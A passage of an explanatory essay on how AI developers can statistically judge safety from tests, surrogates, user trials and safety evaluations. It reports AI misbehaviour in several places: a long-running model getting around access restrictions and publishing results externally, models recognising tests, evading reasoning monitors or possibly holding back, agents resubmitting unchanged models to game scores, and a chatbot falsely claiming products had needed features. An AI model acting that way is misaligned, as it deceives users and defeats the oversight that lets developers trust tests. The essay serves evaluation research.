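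The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the required running time doubles. They may notice almost none of the harm that builds up slowly in users. A model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use may also behave better in tests.

### How much prior evidence can save

The rule of three uses only the test results. Developers usually also know how they trained the model, how its predecessors behaved, and what safeguards surround it. A Bayesian analysis can include this knowledge in a prior, a distribution of how plausible each failure rate is before the test. It then multiplies the plausibility of each rate $\lambda$ by $e^{-\lambda t}$, the chance of seeing no failures in time $t$ at that rate.

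A prior that treats all rates as equally plausible already lowers the requirement. The chance of a further $T$ years without failure is then

$$\frac{t}{t+T}$$

which reaches 99% for five years after 495 failure-free years. This is a third of 1,490 because the calculation averages over possible rates instead of guarding against a high one. By the same formula, a model that has run cleanly for one year has only an even chance of another clean year.

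The saving is far greater if the developer has grounds to believe that the model has no such fault at all. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before testing, that the model is free of serious faults, and let $\lambda$ be its failure rate if it isn't. After $t$ clean years, the chance of a failure within the next $T$ is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,e^{-\lambda t}\,(1-e^{-\lambda T})}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,e^{-\lambda t}}$$

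If $\pi$ is 90%, about 17 failure-free years bring the five-year risk below 1% for any $\lambda$. If $\pi$ is 50%, it takes about 136 years. These figures hold for any $\lambda$ because a frequent fault would probably have appeared during the test, while a fault rare enough not to appear then will probably not appear in the next five years either.

This is a good reply to the claim that testing can never be enough, but it depends on having good grounds for the value of $\pi$. A mathematical proof might justify 90% for a small program with a fixed task, but it is hard to see what would justify it for a language model. A language model samples its words from a probability distribution, and Jones and colleagues found that many queries it normally refuses have a small chance of producing a harmful reply. A strict claim that the system is free of faults would therefore have to rest on the safeguards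 around the model, such as filters and limits on what it can access.

The safety record of earlier releases is limited evidence that a new one is safe. Suppose the first 19 releases in the running example all finished their quarter without serious harm. If each release counts as one independent trial, the 95% upper limit on the chance that the twentieth causes serious harm is still 14.6%. Running more copies of the old releases wouldn't lower that figure, because the risk comes from what the newest round of training changed.

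### Forecasting rare behaviour from the worst queries

Testers can also learn more from each query than whether one reply was harmful. A model that refuses a request 9,999 times out of 10,000 will probably pass a test that asks once. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the query's elicitation probability, the chance $p$ that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They either sample many replies or directly compute how likely the model is to write a particular one.

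They then extrapolate from the most dangerous queries. Each probability becomes a score

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and, by a result from the statistics of extremes, the fraction of queries above a high score should roughly follow

$$\log P(\text{score} > \psi) = a\psi + b$$

The team fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to larger numbers of queries, so every tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor.

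Suppose the most dangerous 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. The values of $-\log p$ are 13.8 and 9.2, so making the queries ten times rarer multiplies $-\log p$ by two-thirds. If this pattern continues, the next values are 6.1, 4.1 and 2.7. The worst query in 10,000 should then produce the behaviour about 0.2% of the time, the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst in a million about 6.5%. An ordinary test with 1,000 queries and one reply to each would almost certainly have found nothing.

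In the main experiments, the unwanted behaviour was giving instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the most effective query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to elicit that behaviour. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that assumed a normal distribution of scores was too low in 72%. Many small probabilities add up, so overall risk could be high even when no single query was especially dangerous.

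The team also wrote 100,000 system prompts giving a model various jobs and personalities, and used multiple-choice questions to test whether it would seek power or resist being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. Developers most need forecasts for questions where no prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not. On those questions the error was 0.14, slightly lower than the simpler method's 0.18.

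The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold jump. Jones and colleagues expect this jump to need only slightly more extrapolation, but their overestimates grew with the length of the forecast when they predicted which model would find dangerous queries more efficiently. A tenfold error would also hide most differences among 20 similar checkpoints, so the method is better suited to spotting a candidate whose risk is a hundred times that of the others.

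Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specified reply, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same harm. A smaller test sampled at least 100 replies per query. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the worst query would produce the behaviour more than half the time. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could repeat such measurements on live traffic and watch whether the highest probabilities are rising. However, the method forecasts only the effect of more queries of the same kind, and five more years would also bring new kinds of queries and longer tasks.

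### What long running has revealed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited, monitored use by some of the company's staff of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. While staff were using it, it did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught, including working around restrictions on what it could access, and the company suspended their use of it.

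In one internal evaluation, a model spent an hour finding a way past a restriction and then published a result outside the company. Earlier models had given up at such obstacles. A test that stopped every run after half an hour would have missed this failure, no matter how many copies of the model it ran.

A more persistent model is also more likely to get around the same restriction in a single run. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a model that stops after three attempts succeeds in about 0.3% of runs, and one that makes a thousand attempts succeeds in about 63%. A failure-free record from a model that gives up easily is therefore poor evidence that a more persistent successor is safe, even if the successor is no more inclined to cause harm.

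Some of the failures consisted of steps that each looked acceptable on their own. OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately was no longer enough, and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause the session. It also turned the incidents into new tests. OpenAI had noticed that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model followed them for longer. This is evidence that risk can rise with running time, although OpenAI published neither the length of the runs nor any failure rates.

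To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. However, the model would not necessarily attempt the same actions in a replay. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

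Several weeks is a short time by the rule of three. If a hundred copies had run continuously for six weeks without a serious failure, they would have accumulated 11.5 years of running, and the 95% upper limit would be 0.26 serious failures per copy per year. At that rate, a copy would have a 73% chance of a serious failure within five years. We can't simply add the weeks before the repair to the total, because the model and its safeguards have changed. Engineers have long used reliability growth models to account for repairs, by extrapolating from how much rarer failures become as developers fix faults. Butler and Finelli found that these models don't remove the need for excessive testing.

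OpenAI concludes that developers should release models in stages, with monitoring and the ability to pause or go back. Its own experience supports this, since the failures occurred among a small group of staff who could stop them. But releasing in stages gives little assurance of safety in advance. By the formula $t/(t+T)$, a developer who wants at most a 1% chance of serious failure in each stage can add only about 1% to the total use so far. Doubling the total would take 69 such stages, and the chance of a serious failure over all of them would still be one half. The main benefit of a staged release is that an early failure harms fewer people.

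### Why a longer time horizon is not a longer safe run

The time horizon, a much-quoted measure of AI progress, is not evidence of how much failure-free running would show that a model is safe. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, finds out how long human experts need for tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

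METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can complete, not how long it can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may have run for only a few hours. The measure also doesn't record whether a model stays safe. If anything, a longer horizon gives developers a reason to leave agents unsupervised for longer, so a safety test has to cover more unsupervised running.

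Even as a measure of capability, the horizon is hard to estimate for the strongest models. In May 2026, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. In one of these tasks, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. For now, developers who need better long-running tests will probably have to do most of the design themselves.

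Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

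METR doesn't publish a time horizon for 99% success, partly because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks. Safety requires success rates far above 99%. Suppose an agent attempted 228 independent tasks, the number Fithian analysed, and caused no serious harm. The 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of serious harm would be about 1.3% per task. At that rate, a service that handled a thousand such tasks a day would have about 13 serious failures daily.

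## Predicting delayed harm from short measurements

Some harms take a year to appear, and a developer who releases a model every quarter can't wait that long to choose each checkpoint. The developer can instead predict the harm from a measurement that changes within weeks, which statisticians call a surrogate. In trials of AIDS drugs, for example, researchers can measure the amount of virus in patients' blood long before they can count deaths.

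### When a surrogate is valid

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set a strict standard for surrogates in clinical trials. A surrogate meets it if, once we know a person's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment they received tells us nothing more about their long-term outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) writes the condition as

$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp A \mid S, X$$

where $A$ is the treatment, $Y$ the long-term outcome, $S$ the surrogate and $X$ whatever the researchers knew about the person beforehand. The symbol $\perp\!\!\!\perp$ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". For a chatbot, $A$ could be the candidate a person used, $S$ their satisfaction after a week and $Y$ their loneliness after a year. The condition then requires that the candidate affects loneliness only in ways that also show up in satisfaction.

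One measurement rarely captures everything, so Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several into a surrogate index. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect past data on people for whom both the short-term measurements and the long-term outcome are available.
2. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the measurements and the people's characteristics. Its prediction is the index, $\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s, X=x]$.
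3. Run a short experiment that randomly assigns people to the old or the new treatment, and take the same measurements.
4. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the two groups' averages.

With $n_1$ people on the new treatment and $n_0$ on the old, the estimated long-term effect is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i \in \text{new}} \mu(S_i, X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i \in \text{old}} \mu(S_i, X_i)$$

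The estimate is correct under three assumptions: people are randomly assigned to treatments, the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogates (Prentice's condition), and the relation between surrogates and outcome is the same in the experiment as in the past data. A developer can guarantee only random assignment. Nobody can check Prentice's condition in an experiment until its long-term outcomes are known, and the past relation may not hold for a new model because the data come from people who used earlier models.

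The method can work well. After the first month, the index's estimates in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. A targeting rule based directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the existing practice.

### A model that satisfies users and leaves them worse off

Suppose a developer measures satisfaction on a five-point scale after a week and well-being on a 100-point scale after a year. In past data, each extra point of satisfaction goes with 4 extra points of well-being, because earlier models satisfied people mainly by giving them better answers. A new candidate raises average satisfaction from 3.8 to 4.1, so the index predicts a gain in well-being of $4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$ points.

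But the new candidate is also pleasant company, and its users spend two hours less with friends each week. If each lost hour costs 0.9 points of well-being, the true effect is $1.2 - 1.8 = -0.6$. In general, the effect is

$$b\,\Delta s + d$$

where $\Delta s$ is the change in satisfaction, $b$ is what a point of satisfaction is worth, and $d$ is the effect that bypasses satisfaction. The index includes only $b\,\Delta s$, so it gets the direction wrong whenever $d$ has the opposite sign and is larger.

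Testing more people would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. With 10,000 users in each group and a standard deviation of one point in satisfaction, the 95% interval for the predicted gain runs from about 1.1 to 1.3, far from the true value of −0.6.

Adding the hours spent with friends to the index would correct it, provided the developer knows how much each hour adds to happiness. Past data may overstate this effect, since people who see their friends often may be happier partly because they are healthier or have more free time.

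### Heart drugs that improved the surrogate

Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if they have frequent extra heartbeats. Some drugs suppress these beats, so suppression looked like a reasonable surrogate for survival. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* describes a pilot study that compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients. The pilot showed that a full trial was feasible but was too small to reveal an effect on deaths.

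The full trial, CAST, began enrolling patients in June 1987. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and the trial randomly assigned only these patients to the drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already responded well on the surrogate.

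After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The death rate was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

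Extra heartbeats predicted death, but suppressing them with these drugs did not prevent it. Monitoring milder problems would not have helped much either, because nonlethal ones such as fainting were about as common on placebo as on the drugs. If the pilot study had divided its patients evenly, each group would have had 100 people. At the final death rates, about eight people would have died in ten months on a harmful drug and three or four on placebo, a difference of only 1.5 standard errors. Similarly, when a developer tests a candidate model on a small group, the test is large enough to show that the surrogate improved but too small to show serious harm.

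### Advertisements that users learn to ignore

Showing more ads beside search results brings in more money at first. But people may learn to ignore ads after seeing many poor ones, or pay more attention to them after seeing good ones. In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang at Google set out to measure these slow changes, which they call ads blindness and ads sightedness.

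Running an ordinary A/B test for longer was not enough, because the difference between the groups mixes the immediate effect of the extra advertisements with the change in the users. The change in the users is so small that seasonal swings can hide it. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), by the same team, explains two ways to separate the two effects.

The simpler design runs the treatment, usually for about three months, and then shows both groups the same advertisements. Any remaining difference in how often the groups click must come from what they saw before. The drawback is that results arrive only after the treatment has ended.

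The other design gives daily results. One fixed group sees the new arrangement every day. Each day, the experimenters also show it to a fresh sample of users who normally see the old one. Both groups see the same thing that day, so a difference in clicking reflects their different past exposure to the new arrangement.

The team tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. To see how this can reverse a result, suppose extra advertisements raise revenue by 6% immediately but eventually make users 9% less willing to click. After $t$ days, revenue relative to the old arrangement is

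$$1.06\,\bigl[1 - 0.09\,(1 - e^{-t/60})\bigr]$$

if the adjustment has a time constant of 60 days. After a week, revenue is still up by about 5%. It falls back to its old level around day 60 and settles 3.5% below it.

Google responded by halving the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. They also found a better short-term measure, the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked, including the pages behind them. It predicted how people's attention would change and, unlike early revenue, was part of the reason they changed their behaviour. Finding this out was slow because each data point came from an experiment lasting about three months.

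### How often short tests get the direction wrong

These two cases are well known because their results were surprising. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom thought such reversals were rare. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The experts also agreed that it is often hard to find a better predictor of a later outcome than the early value of the same outcome, such as early activity for later activity.

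This is good evidence that a developer can usually predict next quarter's return visits from this week's. It is much weaker evidence that a developer can predict harm, since the long-term outcomes in these studies were mostly activity, retention and revenue. Even if only 5% of decisions were wrong, there would be a 64% chance of at least one wrong decision among the 20 releases in the running example.

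Reversals are also concentrated among changes to content quality, and candidate chatbots differ mainly in the content of their replies. Facebook removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, from the news feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts appearing on their screens, but after two years they were less active.

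Sigerson and colleagues describe another problem, which they call metric gaming. Suppose people who are active on day 7 also tend to be active on day 60, so a team uses day 7 activity as a surrogate. The team could raise it by sending everybody a notification every seven days, without necessarily changing activity on day 60. Choosing among 20 candidates by a surrogate can have the same effect unintentionally, because it favours a candidate that improves the surrogate in a new way that may not affect the later outcome.

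A released model also keeps affecting people after the test ends. Satisfaction in the first week can't fully reflect the model's effect on someone in week 30, so Prentice's condition fails for any lasting change to a product. The surrogate may still lead to good decisions, but the developer has to show that by experiment.

### Asking for feedback after the consequences

Developers can also keep using ratings but collect them after the outcome of the chatbot's advice is known. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating that outcome to avoid the wait. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in contrast to the usual reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A chatbot advises a user, the user makes a decision, and a language model simulates what happens next. An evaluator sees this simulated outcome before rating the conversation, and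 the chatbot learns from the rating.

Immediate feedback rewards the value that the user expects, while hindsight feedback rewards the value that the simulator predicts:

$$\text{immediate: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \qquad\qquad \text{hindsight: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

Here $U(s)$ is how good situation $s$ is for the user, $b$ is what the user believes after the conversation, and $P$ is the simulator's prediction. A chatbot can raise the immediate value by making the user too optimistic, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value if the simulator isn't given the conversation. The simulator can make mistakes, but the chatbot gains nothing by trying to cause them.

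The team trained small Llama models to advise shoppers who could not see the products' features. True utility was 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product without the feature they needed. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. With immediate feedback, simulated satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, though neither did.

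They then tried two trained versions on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (wanting to return the product) | 64% | 23% |

A developer comparing the two by immediate ratings would have had no basis for choosing, since they differed by only 0.05, about a third of a standard error. The later rating separated them clearly. Developers can also use later ratings to select checkpoints without any simulation, by asking users a week or a month later how the advice turned out.

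The consequences in this study were easy to simulate because a television either has the feature or doesn't. No one has an equally reliable way to simulate how a year of conversations affects a friendship. Hindsight also helps only if people recognise a bad outcome. In the example by Carroll and colleagues, Bob comes to believe in conspiracy theories and would rate the system highly even in hindsight.

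### Trials that follow chatbot users

The best way to find out whether satisfaction predicts well-being is to follow users and measure both. In the largest such trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*). *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that 12,365 French adults took part, half in each group. The conversation group became lonelier and more depressed than the control group, and their life satisfaction fell. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Yet they rated their conversations as more pleasant, on average, than the control group did.

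Satisfaction and well-being also move in opposite directions in the worked example. But a trial of this size can detect an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations, so a statistically significant effect could still be small. The trial also compared more use of AI with less, rather than one model with another, so its results don't show which candidate a developer should release.

The four-week study of 981 ChatGPT users by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closer to addressing that question. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT daily in one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The heaviest users fared worst. The paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, first reported slightly less loneliness and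 dependence with voice, an advantage that faded with heavy use. The revised abstract, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

That null result is only weak reassurance. Each mode had about 327 users, so the trial could have missed a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all makes people lonelier.

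UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a smaller trial that found neither a clear benefit nor a clear harm from a chatbot. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students texted a randomly chosen student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted another student reported feeling less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), however, found that companion apps relieve loneliness. Both findings could be right if a chatbot conversation helps for an evening but does little over several weeks.

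None of these trials with a stated length lasted more than a month. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, summarises the result as a possible vicious circle in which lonely people turn to chatbots and then become lonelier. But the study did not randomly assign chatbot use, so something else in the participants' lives may explain both changes.

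These findings bear on a promise OpenAI made after withdrawing its GPT-4o update in April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* admits that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and says it was revising its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The post does not specify how long "long-term" is, or how OpenAI would measure and weight satisfaction. The release tests for sycophancy that OpenAI promised soon afterwards address a fault visible in a conversation, not an effect on users over months. Even if OpenAI has kept the April promise in full, satisfaction may be the wrong thing to track, since the French participants enjoyed their conversations while their lives got slightly or considerably worse.

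### A procedure for following users

The developer in the running example could keep the one-week test for choosing a release and use a longer comparison to find out whether such choices are sound:

1. Name the delayed harm, the people it would affect and when it should appear. "People who use the model for company see less of their friends within a year" is specific enough to test.
2. Write down how the harm would come about and choose a measure for each step. Here, evening conversations might replace phone calls, then shared meals, and finally leave the person lonely. The French trial found changes in meals and time with friends within 28 days, so the intermediate steps can show up early.
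3. When releasing a new model, keep a random group of users on the old one. Platforms such as Facebook already keep similar holdout groups, as Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, explains, to measure the combined effect of many changes. Keep a second group on the new model when everyone else moves to the next release, since otherwise the comparison will soon be between the old model and a whole series of successors.
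4. Follow both groups for a year, including people who stop using the product. Then give both groups the same model for a few weeks, as Google did with its advertisements, to see whether the people themselves have changed.
5. After each major release, compare the difference that the surrogate predicted with the difference that appeared. If the surrogate got the direction wrong, replace it before the next selection.

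Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in loneliness with 80% power takes about 6,300 people per group. If only a third of them answer the final survey, the developer needs to enroll about 19,000 per group. Rare harms require larger groups. Detecting a rise from one case in 1,000 users to two takes about 23,500 people per group with complete records. A large consumer service could enroll that many users, but a small company probably could not.

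Users kept on the old model for the comparison miss improvements, and they still need urgent security fixes. If either model turns out to cause serious harm, the developer has to end the comparison early, as the CAST investigators did.

If the developer started one such comparison a year, it would have about five over the life of the lineage. Sigerson and colleagues note that learning an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components. Five comparisons could therefore support at most five measures, and an index with five would leave no data to check the result. The developer would do better to rely on one or two measures from the causal path and use the comparisons to test them.

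Chance can also make a surrogate look better than it is. If one group happens to include more sociable people, it will tend to do better on both the early measure and the later outcome, even if the two models have identical effects. Sigerson and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to split each group at random and take the short-term difference from one half and the long-term difference from the other. A chance advantage in one half then doesn't carry over to the other, so if the surrogate still predicts the outcome across several comparisons, it does so because of the models' effects.

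## Using safety tests to choose a model without spoiling them

A year-long comparison of users would finish too late to guide this quarter's release, so the developer in the running example must rely on safety tests that take hours or days. How much a good result means depends on how the developer uses the test. The developer could train a model to pass it, choose the candidate that scores highest on it, or run it once on a finished candidate and reject the candidate if it fails.

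### Training on a test and checking against it

Training on a safety test reinforces whatever raises the score, which could be safer behaviour or a habit of behaving well only when a question looks like the test. Choosing the highest scorer can't create that habit, but it favours candidates that were lucky or happen to suit the test. A single veto applies the least selection pressure, because one pass or fail carries at most 0.69 nats of information, compared with up to about 3 nats for a choice among 20 candidates.

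In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott (2025) argues that using a test to check a finished model is fundamentally different from training on that test. In MacDermott's example, developers have a list of training ideas, only 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one with the aims they intended. Their test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. But the test is easy to get around, because for every misaligned model that fails, there is another misaligned model with almost the same parameters that passes.

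If the developers penalise failure during training, MacDermott expects the model to pass but have only a 10% chance of being aligned, because training would merely make the misalignment undetectable. If they instead discard each model that fails and train a new one from another idea, the first to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% is, as MacDermott concedes, a judgement about how training behaves, and it depends heavily on the assumption about near twins.

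MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker. Asking strangers to translate a sentence will probably turn one up. But if the searcher first puts up a poster with the sentence and a large cash prize, most of the people they meet will have looked up the translation.

### What a pass is worth

Take a test that passes 95% of safe candidates and 20% of unsafe ones. If a fraction $\pi$ of candidates is safe, the chance that a passing candidate is safe is

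$$\frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + 0.20\,(1-\pi)}$$

If half of the candidates are safe, a candidate that passes the test has an 83% chance of being safe. If only 1% are safe, that chance is 4.6%, because the unsafe candidates that pass outnumber the safe ones that pass by about 21 to 1.

Retrying with new, independent candidates doesn't change these figures, because the first to pass is a random draw from all those that would pass. The only added cost is training, since the developer must train an average of 1.7 candidates to get one that passes if half of candidates are safe, and 4.8 if 1% are.

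Revising a model after each failure is different, because the test then guides the changes. Suppose the developer patches every failed model until it passes. A fraction $f$ of the patches to unsafe models really make them safe, and the rest only hide the fault. The share of finished models that are safe is then

$$\pi + 0.8\,(1-\pi)\,f$$

With $f = 0$, this is just $\pi$, so passing the test adds no information. If half of candidates are safe, about 82% of the repairs would have to be genuine to match the 83% from fresh retries. If only 1% of candidates are safe, 4.5% would be enough. In both cases, revising does better than retrying roughly when the chance that a repair is genuine is higher than the chance that a fresh candidate that passes is safe.

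This explains some of the disagreement about MacDermott's conclusion that training on a misalignment detector is doomed. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals related to alignment, and argues that some are more useful in training and others when held back. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* adds that training on proxies for good behaviour can help produce it. "Doomed" seems too strong where safe candidates are rare and a fair share of repairs fix faults rather than hide them. But the developer needs another test to measure that share, because repaired models and models with hidden faults both pass the test that guided the repairs.

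A second test of the same quality raises confidence from 83% to 96%, but only if its misses are independent of the first test's. If an unsafe model that passed the first test has a 60% chance of passing the second, confidence rises only to 88%, and if such a model always passes the second, confidence doesn't rise at all. Two tests that one team wrote from the same list of dangers could easily miss the same unsafe models. To check for this, the developer could train a throwaway copy of the model against one test and see how well the other still detects the remaining bad behaviour.

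The candidates may not be independent either, as a comment on MacDermott's post notes. The 20 candidates in the running example share a parent. Suppose it is equally likely that all of them inherited a fault from the parent and that none did. If they all have the fault, there is still a 98.8% chance that at least one will pass. A developer who learns only that some candidate passed should therefore still put the chance of a shared fault at about 50%. The number of passes is far more informative, since about 19 should pass if the family is sound and about 4 if it isn't. The developer should therefore keep a record of the failures rather than just move on to the candidate that passed.

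### Keeping one measure out of the search

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) separated their measures this way for most of their experiments. They had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in small open models, including sycophancy and deception. For each fault, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the questions. The researchers then picked the leading method that did best on a separate benchmark the agents knew nothing about. Finally, they tested the chosen method with Petri, an automated audit that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. This was a fair test because they had not used Petri to choose anything.

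The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on Petri for almost every fault and length of conversation. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. In a variation where the agents had to propose more novel methods for two of the faults, the benchmark scores were as good as before or better, but on Petri the novel method did much better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy.

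Chen and colleagues warn that the best benchmark score is biased upwards, because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy results. If all 150 methods had been equally good, the best would have appeared about 2.6 standard errors better than it was. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and one of these models reached the top three on its leaderboard. A developer who reruns a safety test on a failed checkpoint does the same thing. If an unsafe checkpoint passes 20% of the time and each run is independent, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

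In a later experiment, the researchers gave up this separation. They had Claude Sonnet 5 search for data to train an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, this time to improve its Petri score. After more than 50 attempts, the best result was 65%, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The team sensibly rejected methods that made the checkpoint more aware of being tested or more likely to refuse harmless requests. But because the search used Petri scores as its guide, the 65% is weaker evidence than the Petri results for the small models.

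Even a well-kept reserve of tests covers only faults that somebody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare faults have no benchmark, and that some may appear only when an agent works for days. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly warns that AI agents doing safety research may produce convincing results that contain serious errors nobody detects.

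### Models that recognise a test

The calculations so far assume that an unsafe model behaves in a test as it would in use. Suppose instead that a fraction $r$ of unsafe candidates recognise the test and behave well until it ends. The share of unsafe candidates that pass then rises from 20% to

$$0.2 + 0.8\,r$$

If half of the unsafe candidates recognise the test and pass it for that reason, a pass raises confidence that a candidate is safe from 50% to 61%, instead of to 83%. If all of them do, a pass lowers confidence to 49%, because every unsafe candidate passes and a few safe ones fail.

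Recent measurements of test awareness are hard to interpret. According to Forkast, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may just mention them less often. OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how people oversee or grade it, and says this reasoning is not harmful in itself but may not stay visible in what the model writes.

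OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, describes more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding and another, that the new model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He suspects that the model also held back in some biology tests because it detected that it was being tested, but he is guessing from a mixed pattern of scores that could have other causes.

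Developers can make tests harder to tell from real work. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on deployment simulated with the company's internal coding traffic. A developer can also measure how well a model recognises tests by asking it to sort transcripts into tests and real use, with every incentive to do well. If the model can't tell them apart even when it tries, its good behaviour in the tests is stronger evidence of how it will behave in real use, and if it can, the developer knows to discount the tests.

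Rejecting models for talking about being tested is risky, because over repeated rounds it would favour models that recognise tests and don't mention it. It would probably be better to leave these remarks out of the score and use them to decide how far to trust a test result.

### The same behaviour for different reasons

Candidates can also behave alike for different reasons. One might report its mistakes because it is honest, and another because it expects someone to check. If both would give the same answers in every test the developer can run, more testing won't distinguish them.

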